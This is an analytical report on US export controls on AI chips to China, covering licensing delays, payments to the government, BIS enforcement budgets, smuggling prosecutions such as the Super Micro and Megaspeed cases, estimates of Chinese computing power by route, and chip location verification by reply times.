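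BIS was slow with applications of every kind. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. It processed 30,500 applications, 20% below its yearly average for 2019 to 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration, but she took the application counts from BIS's annual reports. She also cited press reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, was delaying applications to read the documents himself.

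A delayed licence stops a sale as a refusal does, so delays can limit the quantity sold. But they are weak evidence that anyone intended such a limit, because the figures cover everything BIS licenses, including some firearms, and the Commerce Department had lost roughly a fifth of its staff. The delays also hurt the administration's own programme. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the full American "AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American alliance, while strengthening enforcement against diversion, according to a summary by the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

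The approvals for Gulf buyers follow that plan more closely than those for China do. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, on security and reporting conditions. By July 2026, according to Warren's letter, BIS had changed the status of the United Arab Emirates so that G42 no longer needed licences for advanced chips. A control on diversion would be expected to work this way, giving a buyer a fixed allowance under supervision and later removing the limit. Warren, however, points to reported concerns that technology sent to the Emirates leaks to China, and to Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. The record supports the diversion reading only if G42 earned its new status by passing checks, and the letter contains no evidence that it did.

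### What a payment to the government shows

Critics objected that the 15% arrangement violates both the Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application. Courts let the government charge exporters for services despite the constitutional ban. But in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, a 1998 case about a harbour tax, the Supreme Court held that such a charge must fairly match the exporters' use of the service. The 15% charge is based on revenue and is unrelated to the cost of processing an application.

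In August 2025, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the payment. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Jensen Huang had negotiated him down. Because a company cannot make the sale without the licence, this negotiation is weak support for the argument that the companies volunteered the money and so paid no tax.

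For the H200, the administration answered this objection by collecting its 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrive for testing, which the Constitution allows. A court that gave more weight to effect than form might still call it a tax on exports, because the tariff exempts chips meant for American data centres and so falls largely on chips that will soon be re-exported. Nvidia would have the clearest standing to sue, but it has little reason to, since it could lose its permission to sell if it won.

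The 15% payment does not address diversion. It could reduce sales a little if Nvidia passed it on to buyers. Nvidia would have to raise its price by about 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18) to keep the same income per chip, and a Chinese company with a fixed budget would then buy 15% fewer chips. But Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, so it could absorb the payment and sell as many chips as before.

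The payment also gives the government a reason to want more sales. If BIS licensed the 850,000 H200s that CNAS estimates the cap allows, at $25,000 each, the tariff would bring in $5.3 billion, more than twenty times BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026. Customs duties go to the Treasury, so the money would pay for inspections only if Congress chose to spend it that way.

The decision to allow H200 sales to China for about $6,000 in revenue per chip suggests that officials either thought the chip fairly harmless or believed, as Sacks and Lutnick argued, that China would do more damage by building its own. A government that thought the sales were a serious danger would not have accepted them for that amount. This inference applies only to the chips on offer. The December 2025 arrangement excluded Blackwell chips at any price, so revenue cannot explain that refusal.

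### Money, officers and checks

BIS has had few people to watch the chips it approves, though the administration has asked for many more.

| Fiscal year | BIS request | BIS funding | Its enforcement unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | $191 million enacted | $87 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million enacted | $122 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million in the House bill | $301 million requested |

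Congress is responsible for much of the shortfall. Kessler defended the 2026 request before a House subcommittee in June 2025 and promised nearly 200 more enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The request was for a 59% increase. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee approved 10.5%. Congress settled on about 23%. For 2027, the House bill would give BIS everything it requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Because appropriators chose the smaller increase, the 2026 budget doesn't show that the controls were never meant to stop diversion.

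BIS weakened its own case. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that BIS had not planned its workforce across the whole bureau since 2016. When GAO asked for the analysis behind a more recent staffing estimate, BIS did not supply the model. GAO also found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that BIS spent the large increases of 2022 and 2023 mainly on controls against Russia and a new office for the security of communications supply chains. Its licensing side had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, though the number of applications it processed in a year had grown by 53% by 2023.

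Most of the money in BIS's 2027 budget request is for enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit's resources were "spread too thin" and that it should be "orders of magnitude larger". He asked for 669 posts instead of 299, and 65 enforcement officials abroad instead of 25. The request includes 290 more agents, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Commerce Department said it needed the money partly to keep semiconductors from being diverted to China and other adversaries, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

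That is what one would expect from a concern about diversion, and the request came only a few months after H200 sales opened. But the administration had already sought a large increase in 2025, before it decided on those sales, so they cannot fully explain the request.

#### Fines

Lutnick also told the appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves in fines. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, had given Congress figures that supported this. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026) compares the enforcement unit's $87 million in funding for fiscal year 2025 with $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, or about three dollars for every dollar spent.

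The largest fines had little to do with smuggled AI chips. BIS fined Cadence $95 million over chip-design software, and in February 2026 it settled with Applied Materials for $252 million over chip-making equipment. Both are large American companies that can pay such fines, while smuggling rings usually cannot and often leave behind only an empty shell company. If BIS judged its agents by the fines they brought in, they would have good reason not to pursue smugglers.

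The administration's favourite comparison is also flattering because it uses a low year, 2024, as the baseline. Kessler said penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which the Justice Department has described as an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration. But in April 2023, under President Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, nearly as much as the 2025 total.

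#### Checks on buyers

An end-use check is a visit to confirm, before shipment, that a controlled item is going to the declared user or, after shipment, that it is still with that user. GAO counted 1,033 checks by BIS in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023. BIS made 1,840 across 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to Diaz Trade Law's summary of BIS's annual report.

Those visits cover every kind of controlled goods, but chips alone far outnumber the visits. CNAS estimated that about 300,000 H200s had gone to buyers outside the United States, enough to fill some 37,500 servers of eight chips each. Sales up to the cap for China would add about 106,000 more. Comparing visits with chips understates how much BIS checks, because one visit to a large data centre can cover thousands of chips. The comparison is fairer for small buyers and distributors, where each visit covers only a few servers and chips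 are easier to pass on.

The quality of the checks matters as much as the number. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS picked high-risk shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up on violations. BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations. The audit covered controls on Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, so it is only indirect evidence about chips for China, but the faults were in the process for choosing and recording checks.

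### The smuggling prosecutions

The Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations between the start of Trump's second term and November 2026. Most of the defendants were in four of the investigations.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Two people shipped tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through other countries | Charged in August 2025 under the Export Control Reform Act |
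| Florida, November 2025 | Four people exported 400 Nvidia A100s and tried to export ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s | Indicted in November 2025 for conspiracy and related offences |
| Texas, December 2025 | A network exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged two other men |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | Three people arranged the diversion of servers to China through a company in South-East Asia | One pleaded not guilty in April 2026; one was a fugitive when the charges became public |

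Only the guilty pleas in the Texas case establish that the defendants committed a crime. The rest of the table is allegation.

The Justice Department announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology". The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s, one of the two chips in the case, to approved customers in China. The two announcements are consistent if the controls are meant to stop diversion, because the smugglers' crime was to evade a licence that a legitimate buyer could now apply for. But if the purpose is to limit China's computing power, as Ganjei's remark implies, allowing H200 sales set back that aim far more than the prosecution had advanced it.

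#### The Super Micro case

The three defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro; a sales manager in Taiwan; and a contractor. Each faces three counts, according to CFO Dive: conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country and conspiring to defraud the United States. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said it had cooperated with investigators, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. Liaw pleaded not guilty in a Manhattan court on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

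According to Converge Digest's account of the indictment, the servers involved in the scheme cost roughly $2.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say about $510 million of American-assembled systems were diverted to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Because the second figure covers only those weeks, the total that reached China could be anywhere between the two, if the allegations are true. News reports often give the total as $2.5 billion.

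The case is large for smuggling but small compared with lawful sales. If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 50,000. Fifty thousand H200s would be 6% of what the January 2026 cap allows China to buy. Even if all the chips were B200s, their combined TPP would be about 13% of the total allowed under the cap. Since the government prosecutes the smuggling but licenses the much larger sales, it must care about something besides the number of chips that reach China, such as who decides where they go.

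The Department of Justice also alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the defendants used false documents and dummy servers to mislead inspectors. If so, some of the end-use checks that BIS counts as passed may have found nothing only because someone had prepared for them.

#### What six investigations can show

Few prosecutions may mean little diversion or little detection. Six investigations suggest about ten smuggling schemes if investigators catch 60% of them, but about 120 if they catch 5%. The cases don't show which rate is closer to the truth, so any estimate of total smuggling has to come from other evidence.

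The cases are also not representative of smuggling as a whole. Prosecutors can most easily arrest people in the United States, so a scheme run entirely between a distributor in one Asian country and a buyer in another may never lead to charges. Because investigations take time, the charges brought in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern shipments from 2024 and early 2025. They provide little evidence about smuggling since the H200 became available by licence.

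Nor would many more convictions settle what the controls are for, since an official with either purpose would have brought all four cases.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The best-documented case has produced no charges. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, which rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement doesn't include the number of chips involved.

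Accounts differ on why Commerce halted its Megaspeed inquiry. *The New York Times* reported on 9 November, largely from unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce investigators and cited Kessler's permission to do so. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives that contact as the reason Commerce halted its work and handed the case over. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which collects the press coverage, gives a milder account in which the investigators declined to meet Nvidia's lawyer and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to act "strictly by the book". According to the same account, Commerce paused its inquiry later in the year because the Justice Department asked it to.

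Commerce denies that senior officials told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. The joint statement mentions neither the emails nor a pause, so it is a better response to the charge of inaction than to the charge of interference. The milder version is more plausible given the public evidence, since agencies commonly stand aside when prosecutors take over. But nobody has published the emails, and the only source for the claim about Kessler's permission is an unnamed official.

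Singapore asked the American authorities for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Checks abroad depend on host governments, so such cooperation matters for stopping diversion, whatever happened inside the Commerce Department. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has also challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

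#### The listing of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in the region on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS does not state in the rule that any diversion took place. It will presumptively deny any application for a licence to supply the companies.

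BIS could have listed Megaspeed sooner without a conviction. GAO describes the list as covering parties that the government reasonably believes pose a significant risk, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about this inquiry since June 2025. A better justification for the delay is that Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company, although Nvidia's decision did not bind other suppliers.

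Other companies besides Megaspeed also escaped listing for a long time. Warren wrote in July that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, after 465 additions in 2023, and cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Most of that pause coincided with the trade truce between Washington and Beijing, during which BIS also suspended its rule on listed companies' affiliates. Bargaining is the most likely explanation for the pause as a whole. The pause meant that BIS set aside one of its main tools against diversion in the same months that it opened sales of the H200.

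The listing may also restrict Megaspeed less than it appears to. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, describes it as barring the company from American-made semiconductors, but most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*, BIS reportedly left out the clause that would extend the listing to more foreign-made products. The strongest AI chips need a licence with or without the listing, but without the clause Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory made abroad.

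## How many chips reach China, by which route

By around the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use AI chips with the combined computing power of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. Smugglers supplied between a sixth and a quarter of that, on the central estimates. The rest came from chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully, rented abroad or made in China, so a policy that only stopped diversion would have left China with most of its computing power.

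The total comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15.

| Route | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Does it involve diversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | No |
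| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Yes |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | No |
| Production in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | No |

ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, was also about 2.8 million. Customs records give some further support. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10% in its collection *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar share of 9% without the rented chips, or 1.8 million out of roughly 20 million worldwide.

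The unit doesn't account for memory. An H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, although ChinaTalk itself considers the H20 arguably better for running trained models.

### Lawful purchases

Before the first controls, Chinese buyers had acquired about 198,000 A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100s. In the year when Nvidia could sell them the A800 and H800, they bought about 237,500 of those chips, equivalent to 155,000 H100s. They then bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s, before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025.

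The H20s cost almost $18 billion, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. An H100 cost roughly $25,000 outside China, so Chinese buyers paid about three times as much for the same arithmetic performance. The October 2023 rule therefore worked rather like a surcharge, though this comparison understates the H20's value because it ignores the chip's fast memory.

#### Beijing's limits on the H20

H20 sales did not recover after the Trump administration agreed in July 2025 to license the chip again. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended that month, but told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, at most 2.5% of that amount, as Chinese regulators discouraged purchases.

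#### The H200 in 2026

The same thing happened with the H200, on a larger scale. Kessler, the head of BIS, said in mid-July that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said sales to Chinese customers were under 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Total data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion, so at $25,000 a chip Nvidia sold Chinese customers fewer than 36,000.

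In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, equivalent to about 96,000 H200s. On 17 November, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

American limits don't explain such low figures. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and ifeng reports that each could buy up to 100,000 H200s. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Beijing had let in only some of the chips, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, but that Beijing wanted them to favour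 Chinese processors for running models. China's approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the 850,000 that CNAS estimates the American cap would allow.

Reuters' sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, more than four times Nvidia's reported sales to China in the two quarters combined. Perhaps Nvidia still owned most of them and had not booked them as sales, or the sources were wrong about the number. If the sources were right, the United States has already allowed the chips' export to China, because American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. But mainland companies cannot use them, and Hong Kong lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments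 reach China*.

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, weaker chips that comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card stays below the limit of 4,800 TPP for chips not made for data centres, the order could add up to 900,000 H100-equivalents, about twice all earlier lawful purchases. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing may block these orders too, but American rules allow sales on this scale.

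### Epoch's estimate of smuggling

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly what the AI developer xAI had at the time. Epoch puts it at about a third of China's total, excluding rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips lowers the share to a little over a fifth.

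Every smuggled chip leaves a lawful supply chain and reaches a user in China, so Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips at both points. It used Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each unknown, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to get a range of totals.

#### Counting chips that went missing

Epoch first listed a dozen alleged cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, the Super Micro servers (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000). The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference between the 136,000 chips the company had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its sites. For Super Micro, Epoch converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips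 by assuming a price of about $31,000 each. At $50,000 each, the total would be 50,000 chips.

Next, Epoch allowed for false or overstated allegations. It assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then subtracted about another fifth to account for inaccurate reporting.

Finally, it divided the result by the share of smuggling that is discovered. Its median estimate of that share is 25%, a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

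A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on this last step. Taking the middle of each range gives 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the other cases, or 191,000 in all. Taking off a fifth leaves 153,000. Then:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the rough version, a detection rate of 80% gives 190,000 and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million, so changing the detection rate alone reproduces almost the whole range. Nobody has measured that rate. Epoch puts it at 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

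#### Counting chips on sale in China

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling smuggled American chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise, and journalists have found dozens of them. Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024, and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer reporters had counted them. Each dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months when the H20 was banned, Epoch raised the upper end of that sales range to allow for a dealer that the *Financial Times* reported had sold almost $400 million worth.

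Some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead of going through dealers. Epoch assumed that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and scaled up its estimate to include the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

#### Combining the two

Epoch averaged the draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the first, and got its median of 660,000. Averaging narrows the range because a very low draw from one simulation is rarely paired with a very low draw from the other. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is therefore higher than the lower limit of either estimate alone. This method assumes that the two estimates have unrelated errors, but both rely on the same few years of press reports, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The true range is therefore probably wider than the published one, particularly at the bottom.

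Trade data offer a check that doesn't rely on informants or a guessed detection rate. Epoch reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap equals about 100,000 chips. Customs offices often disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently, and Epoch says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Still, a gap of that size on one route makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

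### Earlier estimates and Nvidia's objections

Grunewald and Fist made the first estimate of this kind in a working paper for CNAS (2025), which put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. They found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though Grunewald and Fist considered the data patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025.

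| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch assumed that smugglers handled newer models, with Blackwell chips making up about half of those smuggled in 2025.

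The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch modelled the dealers' market on CNAS's method. A single piece of news, the prosecutors' announcement of the Super Micro case, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Nvidia has not published a rival figure. Its earlier objection, that there was no evidence of diversion, was somewhat persuasive when the evidence came mostly from anonymous dealers. It became much less persuasive after Nvidia's own inspection at Megaspeed found 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. House members questioned Jensen Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, and he largely answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. *Jensen Huang hearing*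 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that he told senators two days later that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

Nvidia's compliance would not lower any of these estimates, because smugglers usually get their chips from someone who bought them lawfully. A better objection is that a smuggled H100 may be worth less to its owner than a full H100-equivalent. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk doubts how well they work in large clusters.

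### Renting abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents. This is the largest of the four figures and the least certain, and no other group has published an estimate for renting. ChinaTalk used tender documents and press reports to add up the capacity of data centres that serve Chinese companies, mostly in South-East Asia, then multiplied the total by a factor to account for sites that nobody has found. The largest site it counted is in Johor, Malaysia, where the American company Oracle hosts ByteDance. American cloud companies would not say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

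These chips are often the newest models, which Chinese companies could not buy lawfully. ChinaTalk argues that their distance from China makes them impractical for large training runs, but this is doubtful, because a training run mostly needs fast links between chips in the same building, and its data can be sent in advance. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese company that flew suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia and trained a model there on rented servers.

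The estimate predates the November 2026 rule on remote access, which targets this route. If the rule halved Chinese renting, it would remove about half a million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk estimated had ever been smuggled in.

### Production in China

Huawei's chips account for more than three-quarters of the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese producers. Its 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips come to about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba is second with 70,500. The H100-equivalent figures depend on the makers' specifications, and outsiders have not established how closely the chips' real performance matches them.

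Some of this domestic production depended on foreign silicon. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei relied on a stock of silicon from TSMC through 2024 and 2025 and would have made far fewer chips without it.

Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI computing power after the United States stopped H20 sales. But the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch's estimate is slightly lower, and Epoch expects the figure to fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

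### Did sales fall when the rules tightened?

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled in the first full year after the October 2023 rule, according to its annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

| Fiscal year ending | Customers based in China and Hong Kong | Worldwide | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
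| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The figures cover all Nvidia's products, including gaming cards, and are based on where the customer is headquartered, so some of the goods may never have entered China. They show that the 2023 rule did not reduce Chinese companies' spending or the computing power they bought. These companies acquired 155,000 H100-equivalents in the year when the A800 and H800 were on sale, and then about 180,000 a year in H20s.

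China fell behind in relative terms because sales elsewhere grew much faster. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The licence requirement of April 2025 did stop H20 sales at once, though it was Beijing that kept them low after Washington relented.

Nvidia's worldwide revenue rose in every quarter from early 2024, when it was $26.0 billion, to the quarter that ended in October 2026, when it was $115.8 billion. The company could grow without China because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. The limits on China therefore mostly changed who got the chips, and did not noticeably reduce how many Nvidia sold. This growth is little evidence of whether a worldwide limit would work, because BIS never enforced the caps in the Diffusion Rule.

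### A year of smuggling and a year of permitted sales

Nvidia sold the H20 in China for about 15 months, so a year's sales came to roughly 1.2 million chips:

1,200,000 × 0.15 = 180,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch's median estimate is that 280,000 chips, with the computing power of 480,000 H100s, were smuggled into China in 2025. By that estimate, smuggling supplied less than a quarter as many chips as legal sales but 2.7 times as much computing power. At the low end of Epoch's range, the two routes supplied about the same computing power.

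A year of H20 sales, however, supplied about three times as much memory bandwidth as a year of smuggling, assuming half the smuggled chips were B200s and half were H100s. Each H20 exchanges data with its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 8,000 for a B200 and 3,350 for an H100. Lawful sales probably mattered more than smuggling for running models, though smuggling mattered more for training them.

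The American cap on H200 sales to China would allow about 850,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch estimates were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025 combined.

How much of the intended limit smuggling undid depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the rules, which never set a total for China. If they had bought a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, in line with their share of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2024, they would have bought 4 million. They lawfully bought 460,000, a shortfall of about 3.5 million. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would offset 19% of that shortfall, and its full range would offset between 8% and 45%. Renting would offset another 29%. If Chinese companies would have bought only a tenth of the world's chips, smuggling offset about 43% of the shortfall and renting about two-thirds, so together they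 more than cancelled the limit.

On the first assumption, the controls still deprived China of a great deal of computing power, and legal renting offset more of their effect than smuggling did. An official who wanted to limit China's computing power would have had good reason to deal with renting first. BIS did not address it until November 2026, four years after the first rule.

### Why an effect does not establish an aim

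H200 sales to China were tiny in early 2026 and stopped in November. Beijing caused much of the shortfall for reasons of its own, so the low sales don't by themselves show that the American limit was strict. The 2023 rule did not reduce the computing power that China bought, although BIS had written that it wanted to keep buyers from combining weaker chips to match restricted ones. That failure doesn't show that the rule had a different purpose.

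The amount of smuggling doesn't show the purpose of the controls either. A ban on all sales to a large and willing market will lead to smuggling whether the government wants to control who holds the chips or how many they hold. The unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, to more than 6 million yuan. That suggests supply was short, but it doesn't show whether Washington or Beijing caused the shortage.

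Officials' responses to figures like these tell us more about the purpose of the controls than the figures alone. When BIS saw Chinese companies lawfully buying H800s in 2023, it stopped the sales. In January 2026, seven months after CNAS published its estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, BIS set a cap about six times as high for chips sold under licence. It evidently cared less about the number of chips reaching China than it had in 2023.

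## What monitoring can and cannot verify

A government that worried only about diversion could approve far more sales if it could check on chips after delivery. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the April 2024 paper behind much of the current debate, argued that tracking could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. But a chip's location does not reveal who is using it or for what purpose. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press pointed out that a chip in a Singapore server would have the same location whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

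### How a reply time limits a distance

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because its signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre and are cheap to fake. Most proposals rely on the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge containing an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
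3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Since the message has to travel there and back, a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip within

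d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that is precise enough to rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Johor's data centres are just across the strait from Singapore, while Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

IAPS worked through a harder case using measured times between real data centres. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, so the sender must be within 933 km. No part of China is that close to Osaka, though part of North Korea is. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, so its sender could be up to 4,848 km away. That range includes Japan and most of China, so the result would not rule out the chip being in China, and officials would have reason to investigate.

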